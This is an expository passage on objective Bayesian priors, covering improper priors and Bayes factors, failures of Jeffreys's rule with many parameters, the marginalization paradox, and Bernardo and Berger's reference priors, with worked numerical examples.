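Truncating the prior gives an answer, but the answer depends on the bounds. Suppose there is one observation, x = 2. The posterior probability that θ lies between −5 and 5 is 74% if the prior is truncated at −10 and 10, but 1.4% if it is truncated at −1,000 and 1,000.

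### The arbitrary constant

An improper prior is defined only up to a constant multiple. If 1/λ describes a forecaster's starting point, 5/λ describes it equally well. The constant cancels when she estimates λ, but not when she compares two models.

Bayesians compare two models by multiplying their prior odds by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the models give to the data, each averaged over that model's prior. Suppose one model has a fixed event rate of 0.1 per year, and the other has an unknown rate λ with prior c/λ. After a wait of t years for an event, the first gives the data a density of 0.1e^(−0.1t), and the second gives c/t. A forecaster can therefore make the Bayes factor favor either model by choosing c. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) describes the same problem for improper priors in general.

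Truncating the prior fixes c, because the total mass must then be one, but c depends on the bounds. The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of the fixed rate.

| Rates allowed in the other model | After a wait of 10 years | After a wait of 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 1 per year | 1.9 | 0.12 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ | 10 | 0.41 |
| 10⁻³⁰ to 10³⁰ | 51 | 2.1 |

Her estimate of the rate within the second model is practically the same in the last two rows, but the Bayes factor changes by a factor of five because the wider prior puts more probability on rates that predict the data badly. A wait of 60 years has a chance of only 0.25% if the rate is 0.1, yet with wide enough bounds the Bayes factor favors that fixed rate. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) makes the same point for a normal mean: as the prior widens, the Bayes factor for the fixed value goes to infinity whatever the observation.

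So the forecaster can't use improper priors to test whether an event follows calendar time or investment, though there are some ways around the problem. Jeffreys used a separate method for testing hypotheses. To test whether a normal mean is zero, he put the improper prior 1/σ on the standard deviation in both models, so that the constant cancelled, and gave the mean a proper prior, as Robert and colleagues describe in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008). Others use part of the data to turn the improper prior into a proper one and test the models on the rest, as *Bayesian Inference* (2010) describes. Splitting the data is little use to a forecaster who has one observation or none.

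### Are diffuse proper priors any safer?

Kass and Wasserman argue that the common practice of replacing an improper prior with a very spread-out proper one, such as a normal distribution with an enormous variance, doesn't remove the difficulty. If the proper prior closely approximates the improper one, the two posteriors will behave alike, and a badly behaved posterior often means that the problem itself is hard.

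In one example, several groups of measurements have true means that vary with an unknown standard deviation τ. The prior 1/τ has infinite mass near zero, and the data can never completely rule out that the true means are identical, so the posterior is improper. Replacing this prior with a high-variance normal prior on log τ makes the posterior proper. But if the sample is small and suggests that τ is near zero, the 95% interval for τ changes with the prior variance and is not stable over any range of variances.

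If plenty of data show that τ is clearly above zero, the interval barely depends on how the forecaster cuts off the region near zero. Kass and Wasserman would then treat the posterior's infinite total mass as a technicality, because they care about whether the data dominate the prior.

Berger and colleagues agree that the diffuse proper prior can hide the problem. In a similar model, they find that a popular version puts almost all of the posterior close to zero, so the data have almost no effect. They suggest instead a prior that is flat on τ itself. It is also improper, but its mass near zero is finite, and they report that it gives an excellent posterior. The trouble in this model came from the weight that 1/τ puts near zero, and a diffuse approximation to 1/τ keeps most of that weight.

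Kass and Wasserman know of no simple way to check whether the data dominate the prior. An analyst can see whether two default priors give similar answers, but Kass and Wasserman consider this indirect, since the result may reflect the two priors more than the data. They conclude that the only completely reliable check is to work out a suitable informative prior and see how much the answer changes.

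## Why does Jeffreys's rule go wrong with several parameters?

So far the forecaster has had only one number to learn, the rate of a single event, but most models contain several unknowns. A normal distribution has a mean and a standard deviation, and a model of AI takeoff has many inputs. Jeffreys's rule still gives the same beliefs in every parameterization of such models. But those beliefs can be badly wrong about the quantities people care about, and the errors are often larger with more unknowns.

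For unknowns θ₁, …, θₖ, let ℓ be the log-probability of the data. The Fisher information is now a matrix of k × k numbers, and the entry in row i and column j is

I_ij(θ) = E[ (∂ℓ/∂θ_i) × (∂ℓ/∂θ_j) ]

The diagonal entries are the informations for each unknown alone. The others show how far a change in one unknown resembles, in the data, a change in another. Jeffreys's prior is

prior(θ) ∝ √det I(θ)

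When the off-diagonal entries are zero, the determinant, det, is just the product of the diagonal ones.

Let φ express the same unknowns as θ in a different form, and let J be the matrix of derivatives ∂θ_i/∂φ_j. The chain rule gives I(φ) = Jᵀ I(θ) J, so the determinant gains a factor of (det J)² and its square root gains a factor of |det J|. A joint density gains the same factor under a change of variables, so the proof for one unknown also works for several.

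The counting interpretation also holds with several parameters. With plenty of data, √det I is proportional to the number of distinguishable combinations of parameter values per unit volume, so Jeffreys's prior gives each distinguishable combination equal weight.

### Many means and one standard deviation

For one observation from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the diagonal entries of the Fisher information matrix are 1/σ² and 2/σ², and the others are zero. The determinant is 2/σ⁴, so the prior is proportional to 1/σ². If μ were known, the rule would give 1/σ. Each unknown mean adds another factor of 1/σ, so with k means and a common σ the prior is proportional to 1/σ^(k+1).

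Jeffreys found the determinant rule's result unacceptable, and Kass and Wasserman explain why using an example with 30 observations. For a given sample mean and pooled variance, an analyst who uses the rule would be no less certain about a mean when estimating ten means than when estimating only one.

Suppose an analyst measures ten objects three times each with the same instrument. Let S be the sum of squared deviations of the measurements from their own object's average. Each object's three deviations add up to zero, so only two are independent, and S contains 20 independent deviations. With the prior 1/σ, the posterior for each object's true value has 20 degrees of freedom and a scale based on S/20. With 1/σ¹¹, the prior from Jeffreys's rule, the posterior has 30 degrees of freedom and a scale based on S/30, as if the analyst had known all ten true values when calculating S. Its 95% intervals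 are 20% shorter and contain the true value only 89% of the time.

Jeffreys's remedy was to judge the means independent of the standard deviation σ and treat them separately, which gives a flat prior on the means and a 1/σ prior on σ. Statisticians also use a more general version, which applies the one-parameter rule to each parameter with the others held fixed and multiplies the results. Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis* that this version is not invariant.

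Applying Jeffreys's rule to one parameter at a time can give different priors depending on which parameters the analyst chooses. Suppose an analyst describes a normal distribution by σ and the ratio μ/σ instead of by σ and μ. The rule then gives a flat prior on the ratio and 1/σ on σ. Converted to a prior on μ and σ, this becomes 1/σ², which Jeffreys rejected. To get 1/σ, the analyst has to decide that the mean, rather than the ratio, is the natural second parameter, a decision Jeffreys's rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

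### A variance that comes out half as large

More data doesn't always remove the error in the intervals. In a case Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described in 1948, someone measures each of n objects twice with the same instrument to estimate the instrument's error variance σ². Each new object adds two measurements but also a new unknown mean.

Kass and Wasserman give the posterior mean of σ² under both priors. It is S/(2n − 2) under the determinant rule, whose prior is 1/σ^(n+1), and S/(n − 2) under 1/σ. Each pair adds σ² to S on average, so as n grows the first estimate converges to σ²/2 and the second to σ².

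If the true variance is 100 and there are 1,000 pairs, S will be about 100,000. The determinant rule then gives an estimate of 50 with a posterior standard deviation of only 1.6, so the true variance is about thirty standard deviations away. The prior 1/σ gives an estimate of 100 with a standard deviation of 4.5.

Averaging over the possible values of one object's mean multiplies the likelihood for σ by a factor of σ, which allows for the mean being unknown. The determinant prior has an extra 1/σ for each object, which cancels that allowance. Ghosh finds that with k measurements per object, the estimate settles on (k − 1)/k of the true variance, so it would still be 10% too low with ten measurements each. He notes that maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data most probable and uses no prior, has the same bias.

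### A sum of squares that comes out too large

In 1959 Charles Stein published an example with k unknown means, each observed once with a known standard error of 1. The information matrix doesn't depend on the means, so Jeffreys's prior is flat. This works well for any single mean μᵢ, because its posterior is a normal distribution centred on the observation xᵢ, and the posterior intervals have exactly the right coverage.

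Now suppose the analyst wants the sum of the squared means, which might measure the total strength of a signal. The posterior mean of μᵢ² is xᵢ² + 1, because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. But noise has already inflated xᵢ², which on average is μᵢ² + 1. The analyst should subtract k from the sum of the xᵢ² to correct for this, but the posterior mean adds k, so it is too large by 2k on average.

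If 100 normal means all equal 1 and each is observed once with variance 1, the sum of the squared means is 100, and the squared observations add up to about 200. Jeffreys's rule puts a flat prior on the means, which gives the sum of their squares a posterior mean of about 300 and a standard deviation of about 32, so the posterior nearly rules out the true value. Subtracting the number of means from the sum of the squared observations gives about 200 − 100 = 100. A prior that is flat on the distance of the means from the origin, √(Σμᵢ²), also gives an answer close to 100.

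Making the prior proper doesn't help. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2015) report in *Overall Objective Priors* that normal priors with a variance of 1,000 give practically the same wrong answer. This posterior still passes the usual tests of consistency. According to Kass and Wasserman, nobody could construct a finite set of bets against it with a guaranteed expected profit.

### Three observations in a thousand cells

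Jeffreys's prior can also go wrong when it is proper. Berger and colleagues imagine a table with 1,000 cells and three observations, two of which fall in cell 240 and one in cell 876. The unknowns are the 1,000 cell probabilities, which add up to one. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the product of θᵢ^(−1/2) over all cells, and it has the same effect as adding half an observation to each cell. The estimate for cell 240 is

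(2 + ½) / (3 + 1,000 × ½) = 2.5/503, or about 0.5%.

Suppose three observations fall into 1,000 cells, two in cell 240 and one in cell 876. Jeffreys's prior adds half an imaginary observation to each cell, 500 in all, so the 998 empty cells together get 99.2% of the estimated probability, while cell 240 gets 0.5% and cell 876 gets 0.3%. A flat prior adds a whole observation to each cell, which lowers cell 240 to 0.3%. Adding nothing gives an improper posterior whenever a cell is empty.

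If the analyst cares only about cell 240, she can group the other 999 cells together and treat each observation as a yes-or-no trial. Jeffreys's rule for that simpler model gives 2.5/4, or 62.5%. But she can't do this for every cell at once, because each empty cell would get 0.5/4, or 12.5%, and the estimates would add up to more than 12,000%.

Berger and colleagues look for one prior whose answers are close, on average, to these single-cell answers. They recommend adding roughly 1/1,000 of an observation to each cell, which gives cell 240 about 50%, cell 876 about 25% and the empty cells together the remaining 25%. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) calls this the most promising of their methods. It is more critical of how little the methods share with the original reference priors, which start from a clearly stated problem and typically have a single solution.

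### Evenly spread over everything, and opinionated about one thing

These errors all occur because a prior spread evenly over many unknowns at once usually strongly favors certain values of some function of them.

In Stein's example, the function is the sum of the squared means. The volume of a ball in k dimensions is proportional to the k-th power of its radius, so with 100 means, a flat prior puts 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as much weight on sums between 200 and 400 as on sums between 100 and 200. The data have to offset this weight on large sums.

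For the table, a useful function is the chance that two observations fall in the same cell. Under Jeffreys's prior with 1,000 cells, that chance is 0.3%, and the chance of any match among three observations is 0.9%. Someone who held this prior should have been very surprised by the data. If we instead add 1/1,000 to each cell, the chance that two observations match is 50%.

| Number of means or cells | Stein: weight on each doubling of the sum, relative to the one before | Table: prior chance that two observations share a cell |
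|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 32 | 25% |
| 100 | 10¹⁵ | 3% |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ | 0.3% |

Suppose an analyst measures 1,000 objects with one instrument, whose errors have an unknown standard deviation σ. If σ were half as large, the measurements could distinguish twice as many values of each object's mean, and so 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many combinations of means. Jeffreys's rule gives weight to every distinguishable combination, so it pushes σ towards zero, although the analyst has no interest in the individual means.

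Berger and colleagues say that in higher dimensions Jeffreys's prior always seems to be either "too diffuse" or "too concentrated", and that they know of no example with several unknowns in which they would recommend it. This is slightly too strong, because Jeffreys's prior coincides with the reference priors in one of their own examples. In that example, a system fails when the stress on it exceeds its strength, and stress and strength follow exponential distributions with unknown means. The priors coincide whether the quantity of interest is either mean or the probability that the system survives. Still, how well Jeffreys's prior works depends a great deal on the quantity of interest. For two correlated normal variables, they report that it gives natural posteriors for the means and standard deviations but quite inferior ones for the correlation.

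Kass and Wasserman warn against trusting default priors when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. Two thousand measurements would normally be a large sample, but Neyman and Scott's problem has 1,001 unknowns to estimate from them.

### The marginalization paradox

In 1973 Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek described a different kind of problem, the marginalization paradox. In certain models, two seemingly correct ways to calculate a posterior for the same quantity from the same prior give different answers.

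The problem can arise when a stranger at a bus stop wants to know the ratio ρ of the rates at which two bus lines arrive. Suppose arrivals on each line follow a Poisson process, with rate λ for line B and ρλ for line A. She waits a minutes for the first A bus and b minutes for the first B bus. Let z = b/a. Her prior is proportional to 1/ρ for the ratio and flat for λ.

The probability density of the two waits is ρλ² e^(−λ(ρa + b)). Averaging over λ with the flat prior gives 2ρ/(ρa + b)³, and multiplying by 1/ρ gives

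posterior(ρ) ∝ 1/(ρ + z)³.

The answer depends on the waits only through z. A friend who hears only the value of z should then be able to reach the same answer. The density of z is ρ/(ρ + z)², which doesn't involve λ at all, and with the prior 1/ρ the friend gets

posterior(ρ) ∝ 1/(ρ + z)².

If both waits are ten minutes, z = 1, and the stranger gives a 25% chance that line A runs more often, while the friend gives 50%. The friend can't remove this disagreement by choosing a different prior on ρ, because a prior that matched the stranger for every z would have to contain the factor 1/(ρ + z), which changes with the data.

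This can't happen with proper priors. Jaynes objected that the paradox comes from careless reasoning about infinite quantities, and that a careful analysis would show that the two people have different prior information. He thought the paradox had done "far more damage to the cause of scientific inference" than any other.

*The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (Wallstrom, 2007) notes that Jaynes and Stone both thought an improper prior makes sense only as a limit of proper ones, but disagreed about the kind of limit. Jaynes, like Jeffreys, fixed the data and let the prior widen, which leads to the usual formula for the posterior, likelihood times prior. Stone instead required the gap between the proper posteriors and their limit to vanish on average over the data. Berger, Bernardo and Sun's test for permissible priors has a similar requirement.

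One of Stone's examples shows how much the two limits can differ. Let x be normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and let the prior be e^θ. The usual formula gives a posterior centred on x + 1. Now approximate e^θ by a normal prior with mean 10,000 and variance 10,000. For x near zero, this proper prior also gives a posterior centred near x + 1. But someone who held this prior would expect x to be near 10,000, a hundred prior standard deviations from zero, and for such x the posterior is centred almost exactly on x. As the mean and variance grow together, Stone's limit is therefore a posterior centred on x rather than x + 1.

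Wallstrom showed that if a posterior for all the unknowns is a limit in Stone's sense, then the posterior it implies for any one of them is too. The calculations then can't contradict each other, because we no longer assume that the posterior for one unknown must come from Bayes's formula with a prior of its own.

The stranger's flat prior on λ is not such a limit. She always gives a 25% chance that ρ exceeds the observed z, yet ρ exceeds z exactly half the time, whatever the true rates are. With 1/λ in place of the flat prior, she gets 50% and agrees with her friend. This is also Jeffreys's prior for the two lines, so the determinant rule does well here, but it doesn't always. Ghosh lists the marginalization paradox among the rule's problems.

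Changing the prior doesn't always remove the paradox. The prior 1/σ, which corrected the estimates for normal measurements, produces the paradox when the quantity of interest is μ/σ, even though this prior is a limit in Stone's sense. Wallstrom argues that the posterior calculated from all the data is sound in that case, and that the mistake is to look for a prior on μ/σ alone that would reproduce it.

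His solution has a drawback, because limits in Stone's sense exist for simple shifts of location and changes of scale, but apparently not for the standard ignorance priors in most multivariate problems. Wallstrom therefore still regards the paradox as a serious challenge to the idea that each state of information has its own prior.

### Parameters that the data barely constrain

In many scientific models, the data determine a few combinations of the parameters well and barely constrain the rest. *Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2022) tests Jeffreys's prior on models of this kind. One describes a mixture of radioactive substances with different, unknown decay rates, and the data are 26 noisy readings of total radioactivity over time.

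With three substances, Jeffreys's prior gives a reasonable fit. With 26 substances and the same readings, the posterior's average prediction is more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit. An analyst with 26 substances should also expect to learn less than one bit about the decay rates from the readings. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

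They explain the cause with a long, thin cone. Measure all lengths in standard errors, and let the cone be 50 units long and at most one unit wide. An experiment can locate a point along the cone but not across it, because the cone is too thin. With 26 parameters, 25 describe the position across the cone. Jeffreys's prior spreads weight evenly over the cone's volume, so its density at distance θ from the tip is proportional to θ²⁵. An observation of 10 then gives a posterior centred on about 12, two standard errors too far towards the thick end. No observer could have detected the thickness that causes this shift.

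Enough data would let us measure the thin directions, and Jeffreys's prior is the right one in the limit of infinitely many repetitions of an experiment. But Abbott and Machta say that real models commonly have directions 10⁻¹⁰ times as important as the main one, and resolving those would take 10²⁰ repetitions. Jeffreys's prior is the same for one repetition as for 10²⁰, because repeating an experiment multiplies the whole information matrix by a constant, which cancels when the prior is normalized.

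*In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) finds a related problem with missing data. Analysts commonly assign independent priors to the parameters that determine which observations go missing and those that describe the outcomes. With many parameters, this amounts to a firm belief that there is almost no selection bias. When there is some, the estimates can have a bias of the same order. With a single normal mean, by contrast, the data quickly outweigh even a prior with a variance of 10¹⁰⁰.

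Jeffreys's prior can still be useful with many parameters. Kosmidis and Zietkiewicz (2023), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression*, studied models that predict a yes-or-no outcome from many variables. They multiplied the likelihood by Jeffreys's prior, took the peak of the product as the estimate and then rescaled it. In a large computer experiment, the rescaled estimates were accurate on average, even where maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate. This supports using the prior to stabilize estimates. It gives little evidence about whether the full posterior can be trusted, and the need to rescale suggests that the peak alone is inaccurate.

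Abbott and Machta propose choosing the prior that maximizes the information that the planned amount of data is expected to give about the parameters, an idea they developed in 2018 with Henry Mattingly and Mark Transtrum. In the radioactivity model, adding substances beyond the third has almost no effect on this prior, and the expected information stays about the same. But the prior is hard to compute, and it usually puts all its weight on separate points, so taken literally as a belief, it would rule out nearly every combination of decay rates. They suggest smoother approximations for practical use. Any such prior has to change with the amount of data the analyst expects to collect, and it approaches Jeffreys's only when that amount is practically unlimited.

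## How do the reference priors of Bernardo and Berger work?

Abbott and Machta's prior depends on the planned amount of data because it maximizes how much a forecaster should expect to learn from that amount. In 1979, José Bernardo also started from expected learning, but he imagined repeating the experiment without limit and maximized what would be learned about one chosen unknown at a time. James Berger joined him in developing the method in the late 1980s. Their reference priors agree with Jeffreys's rule for most models with one unknown but often differ from it for models with more.

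### How much an experiment can teach

Bernardo measured how far data move a belief by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and the posterior, which Berger and colleagues call the logarithmic divergence. The divergence of a density b from a density a is

∫ a(θ) log( a(θ) / b(θ) ) dθ

The divergence is zero if the two densities are the same and positive otherwise. Re-expressing θ multiplies both densities by the same stretching factor, which cancels in their ratio, so the divergence is the same whether θ is expressed as a rate or a waiting time.

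Let a be the posterior after some data x, and let b be the prior q. Averaging the divergence over all the data that someone with the prior q expects gives the expected information:

Info(q) = ∫∫ q(θ) p(x | θ) log( posterior(θ | x) / q(θ) ) dx dθ

Suppose the forecaster knows that the average wait for an event is either 1 year or 100 years, and she will learn only whether at least one event happens next year. The chance of at least one event is 63% if the average wait is 1 year and 1% if it is 100. If she starts at 50:50 between the two waits, the expected information is 0.39 bits. If she is already 99% sure of the short wait, it is 0.01 bits, because there is little left for her to learn.

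If she keeps watching year after year, she will eventually know which wait is right. Over all those years, she expects to gain a total of 1 bit if she started at 50:50, and 0.08 bits if she started at 99:1. Bernardo calls this expected total the missing information, and the reference prior is the prior that makes it as large as possible. For a finite list of possibilities with no other constraint, the reference prior gives each possibility the same probability.

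### Why the number of repetitions goes to infinity

It would be simpler to maximize the information from the data she actually plans to collect. With one year of watching, the best prior in this example puts 43% on the short wait, a small change. With a continuous unknown, the changes are drastic. Take a single yes-or-no trial with an unknown chance p of success. The prior that maximizes the expected information puts half its weight on p = 0 and half on p = 1. Under this prior the trial yields 1 bit on average, compared with 0.44 under Jeffreys's prior and 0.28 under a flat one. But after one success, anyone who held this prior would be certain that every later trial will succeed.

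This prior also does badly with more data. After 100 trials it has still yielded at most 1 bit of information, while Jeffreys's prior yields about 2.9 bits and the flat prior about 2.7. Abbott and Machta's priors usually have the same discrete form, and Berger and colleagues, in their later chapter, find that form unappealing in practice.

Bernardo (2011), in *Discussion of "Objective Priors"*, explains that he wanted the prior that maximizes everything one could still learn about the quantity. He took the limit of infinitely many repetitions because only they would supply all of that information, and he denies that he did so for mathematical convenience. He repeats the whole experiment, which can differ from letting the sample grow. If the plan is to keep records for 20 years, one imagines many separate 20-year records rather than one longer record.

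For a continuous unknown, the missing information is infinite under any spread-out prior, since no finite number of bits can specify a real number exactly. But one can still compare priors. If the model is regular, which means roughly that the posterior approaches a normal distribution as data accumulate, the expected information from k repetitions is about

½ log(k / 2πe) + ∫ q(θ) log( √I(θ) / q(θ) ) dθ

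where I(θ) is the Fisher information. This is Clarke and Barron's penalty, averaged over the prior. The first term grows forever but is the same for every prior. The second is largest when q is proportional to √I(θ), which is Jeffreys's prior, and for any other q it falls short by exactly the divergence between the two. For yes-or-no trials, the flat prior's shortfall approaches log π − 1, or 0.21 bits, as the number of trials grows.

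The statistician J. K. Ghosh called this procedure odd in a comment printed with the dialogue by Irony and Singpurwalla. After many repetitions the posterior is a spike, so the procedure compares the prior with something vastly different from it. He thought the results were sensible only because the formula happens to split into a huge constant and a reasonable comparison of priors.

Berger and colleagues say that a prior π maximizes the missing information if, on any bounded range of θ, the difference Info(π) − Info(q) after k repetitions has a limit of at least zero as k grows, for every other prior q. They require a reference prior to have this property and to be permissible, but consider permissibility much less important.

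The choice of divergence can also change the prior. In another comment on the dialogue, the statistician D. R. Cox asked whether a single number can capture the information in a distribution. The chi-square distance in Malay Ghosh's *Objective Priors* leads to Beta(1/4, 1/4) for a yes-or-no trial, instead of Jeffreys's prior. Bernardo sees no reason to prefer Ghosh's result, and argues for the logarithmic measure partly because it is additive, meaning that the information from two experiments is the information from the first plus what the second then adds. Additivity is a good reason to choose a measure of information, but it doesn't matter to someone who isn't trying to maximize information.

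### The 2009 formula as a recipe

The definition tells us how to compare two priors but doesn't say how to find the best one. Berger and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, one can compute it directly for a model with one continuous unknown:

1. Choose any convenient positive starting prior, and a value of θ to treat as true.
2. Simulate k repetitions of the whole experiment with that θ.
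3. Calculate the posterior from the starting prior, and note the logarithm of its density at the true θ.
4. Average this logarithm over many simulations and take the exponential. Call the result f(θ).
5. Do the same for other values of θ. As k grows, the ratios between the values of f approach the ratios between the values of the reference prior.

The method gives a high prior density to values of θ that the repeated experiment would estimate precisely. The starting prior does not affect the result, because with enough repetitions the data overwhelm it.

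In a regular model, the posterior after k repetitions is nearly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(kI(θ)). The true value lies z standard deviations from the centre, where z is itself a standard normal variable, so the logarithm of the density at the true value is

log √(kI(θ)/2π) − z²/2

The average of z² is 1. Averaging and taking the exponential therefore gives

f(θ) = √(kI(θ)) / √(2πe)

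Everything except √I(θ) cancels in the ratios, and what remains is Jeffreys's prior.

### A model without a Jeffreys prior

The recipe also works where Fisher information can't be used. Suppose that buses run exactly every θ minutes and that the stranger at the bus stop, who doesn't know θ, arrives at a random moment. Her wait x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to θ, so its density is 1/θ over that range.

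Jeffreys's rule doesn't apply to this density. The slope of its logarithm with respect to θ is −1/θ for every x, whereas in a regular model the slopes average to zero. The average squared slope is 1/θ² for one wait but n²/θ² for n waits, although the information from independent observations should add up to n/θ². Minus the average second derivative, an equivalent formula in regular models, gives the negative number −1/θ².

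To use the recipe, suppose she observes k waits, the longest being t. The interval can't be shorter than t. With a starting prior of 1/θ, the posterior density is k tᵏ/θᵏ⁺¹ for θ above t. The logarithm of this density at the true θ is

log k + k log(t/θ) − log θ

The ratio t/θ behaves like the largest of k random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of its logarithm is −1/k. The whole expression therefore averages log k − 1 − log θ, and

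f(θ) = (k/e) / θ

The reference prior is 1/θ, and in this case the answer is already exact with one repetition.

After a single wait of 10 minutes, the stranger's posterior density is 10/θ² for intervals above 10 minutes. Its median is 20 minutes, and she can be 95% sure that the interval is under 200. That bound fails only when the wait is less than a twentieth of the interval, which happens exactly 5% of the time. A flat prior would have given her no posterior, because 1/θ has infinite total mass above 10. If she had observed ten waits, the longest being 10 minutes, her bound would have been 13.5 minutes. The gap between this bound and the longest wait shrinks roughly like 1/n, much faster than the usual 1/√n, and the reference posterior matches this rate without any special treatment.

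### When only the computer can find the prior

Berger and colleagues ran the recipe numerically on two harder models. In one, the data are spread uniformly between θ and θ². They computed the prior at nine values of θ, using 1,000 simulations of 500 observations for each. The points lay almost exactly on the curve 1/(θ − 1), so Berger and colleagues guessed that this was the prior. They later found the exact formula, which showed that the guess was wrong. The ratio of the exact prior to the guess changes by about a third over the full range of θ, although the two are nearly proportional over the nine values they used.

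The other model is a triangular distribution between 0 and 1 whose peak is at an unknown point θ. The usual formula for its Fisher information gives a negative number, so it has no Jeffreys prior. Thirteen computed points of the reference prior, each based on 5 million simulated observations, fit the Beta(1/2, 1/2) density nearly perfectly. Berger and colleagues argue informally that this density is the exact reference prior, but they don't prove it. The first example is a reason to give their argument more weight than the fit.

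They found no equally simple formula for models with several unknowns, and such models are where a replacement for Jeffreys's rule is most needed.

### One unknown at a time

Maximizing the missing information about all the unknowns together usually leads back to Jeffreys's determinant rule and its errors. Bernardo's solution was to put the unknowns in order. The forecaster first chooses the parameter of interest, the one she wants to learn about. The other unknowns are nuisance parameters, which the model needs but she doesn't care about. With one of each, φ and λ, the procedure is:

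1. Hold φ fixed. The model now has one unknown, so the one-parameter method gives a prior for λ given φ.
2. Average the probability of the data over λ with this prior. The result is a model in which φ is the only unknown.
3. Apply the one-parameter method again to get a prior for φ, and multiply the two priors.

With more than one nuisance parameter, the forecaster removes them one by one, starting with the least important. If the prior for a nuisance parameter is improper, she can't average over that parameter, so she works on a bounded range and lets the range grow. Bernardo told Irony and Singpurwalla that the order of the nuisance parameters usually makes no difference, but the choice of ranges can.

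Regular models allow a shortcut based on the Fisher information. The prior for λ given φ is the square root of the Fisher information about λ alone. The prior for φ is a geometric average, over λ, of the precision with which the data determine φ when λ is also unknown. This precision is the square root of the ratio of the information matrix's determinant to its entry for λ.

Take a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. If μ is of interest, the method gives 1/σ, the prior that Jeffreys reached by setting his own rule aside. Now suppose that the quantity of interest is φ = μ/σ, the mean measured in standard deviations. In terms of φ and σ, the information matrix has the entry (2 + φ²)/σ² for σ and the determinant 2/σ². The prior for σ given φ is again 1/σ, but the precision for φ is √(2/(2 + φ²)), so the reference prior is

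prior(φ, σ) ∝ 1 / ( σ √(2 + φ²) )

This prior differs from 1/σ on μ and σ. Demortier, Jain and Prosper (2010) work through this case in *Reference priors for high energy physics* and show that the new prior removes the marginalization paradox that 1/σ produces for μ/σ. They note that lacking information about μ is not the same as lacking information about μ/σ.

The procedure also fixes the problem with the 1,000-cell table. If the analyst is interested in cell 240, the reference posterior for its probability is the same as if she had grouped all the other cells together, with a mean of 62.5%.

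Demortier and colleagues explain how far the invariance of reference priors extends. A forecaster can re-express the parameter of interest in any one-to-one way and redefine the nuisance parameters as she likes, even by mixing in the parameter of interest. But if she mixes a nuisance parameter into the parameter of interest, she changes the question and therefore the prior.

### The ratio of two means

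Suppose someone measures two quantities α and β, each with a normal error of standard deviation 1, and wants to know their ratio φ = α/β. The Fisher information matrix doesn't depend on α or β, so Jeffreys's prior is flat in both.

For the reference prior, write the model in terms of φ and β, with α = φβ. The information about β for a fixed φ is 1 + φ², which doesn't depend on β, so the prior for β given φ is flat. The determinant is β², so the precision for φ is |β|/√(1 + φ²). Using the same range of β for every φ, the average over β contributes only a constant, and the prior for φ is 1/√(1 + φ²). Translating back to α and β multiplies this by 1/|β|:

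prior(α, β) ∝ 1/√(α² + β²)

The two priors are easiest to compare on a plot with α and β as axes, where each value of the ratio is a straight line through the origin. The flat prior gives equal weight to equal areas, so it puts seven times as much weight between 10 and 11 units from the origin as between 1 and 2. The reference prior gives equal weight to rings of equal width, and to every direction.

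If the measurements are x and y, the reference posterior gives the line for φ a weight of e^(−d²/2) per degree, where d is the distance from the measured point to that line:

d = |x − φy| / √(1 + φ²)

The flat prior multiplies this by another factor that gives more weight to lines close to the measured point. With x = 0 and y = 2, the probability that |α| < |β| is 86% under the flat prior and 78% under the reference prior. When the measured point is many standard errors from the origin, the two posteriors are almost the same.

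It is not obvious that 78% is the better answer. One test is to compare how often the true line lies within 45° of the line through the measured point with the average probability each posterior gives for this. If the true point is two units from the origin, the line is that close 86% of the time. The flat prior's average is also 86%, and the reference prior's is 81%. If α and β are both tiny compared with the errors, the measured direction is pure noise, so the true line is within 45° half of the time. The flat prior's average is then 69% and the reference prior's is 64%. So the reference prior is overconfident less often but a little too cautious elsewhere. With only one nuisance parameter, the gain is modest.

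A standard frequentist method keeps every ratio for which d is below 1.96. The resulting set contains the true ratio exactly 95% of the time, but if the measured point is within 1.96 units of the origin, the set contains every possible ratio. Bernardo mentions this as a problem where nobody should want to match the conventional solutions.

### One model, many priors

A reference prior depends on the question. For the same two measurements, the method gives at least three different priors:

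| Quantity of interest | Reference prior on (α, β) |
|---|---|
| α or β alone | Constant |
| Ratio α/β | 1/√(α² + β²) |
| Distance from the origin, √(α² + β²) | 1/√(α² + β²) |
| Product αβ, both known to be positive | √(α² + β²) |

Berger and Bernardo derived the prior for the product in 1989. It puts more weight far from the origin, whereas the prior for the ratio puts more weight close to it.

Philip Dawid, one of the discoverers of the marginalization paradox, objected in his comment on Irony and Singpurwalla that the resulting posteriors don't obey the ordinary rules of probability. His example is the probability that several means lie inside a sphere around the origin. The reference prior for the means gives one answer, and the reference prior for the sum of their squares gives another. If one dents the sphere very slightly, the question is no longer about the sum of squares, and the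 probability may have to jump. The two measurements above are a smaller example of the same conflict. The probability that α is smaller than β in absolute size is 86% under the reference prior for α and 78% under the reference prior for the ratio.

A forecaster or decision-maker usually needs all the parameters at once and can't switch priors between questions. Berger, Bernardo and Sun's 2015 paper on overall priors offered several ways to choose a single prior, and a later chapter by Berger and colleagues summarizes them.

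The easiest case is when the quantities of interest already share a reference prior, as μ and σ do in a normal model. Otherwise, one can pick, from a convenient family of priors, the one whose posteriors come closest, on average, to the reference posteriors for the separate quantities. This method led to adding 1/1,000 of an observation to each cell of the large table.

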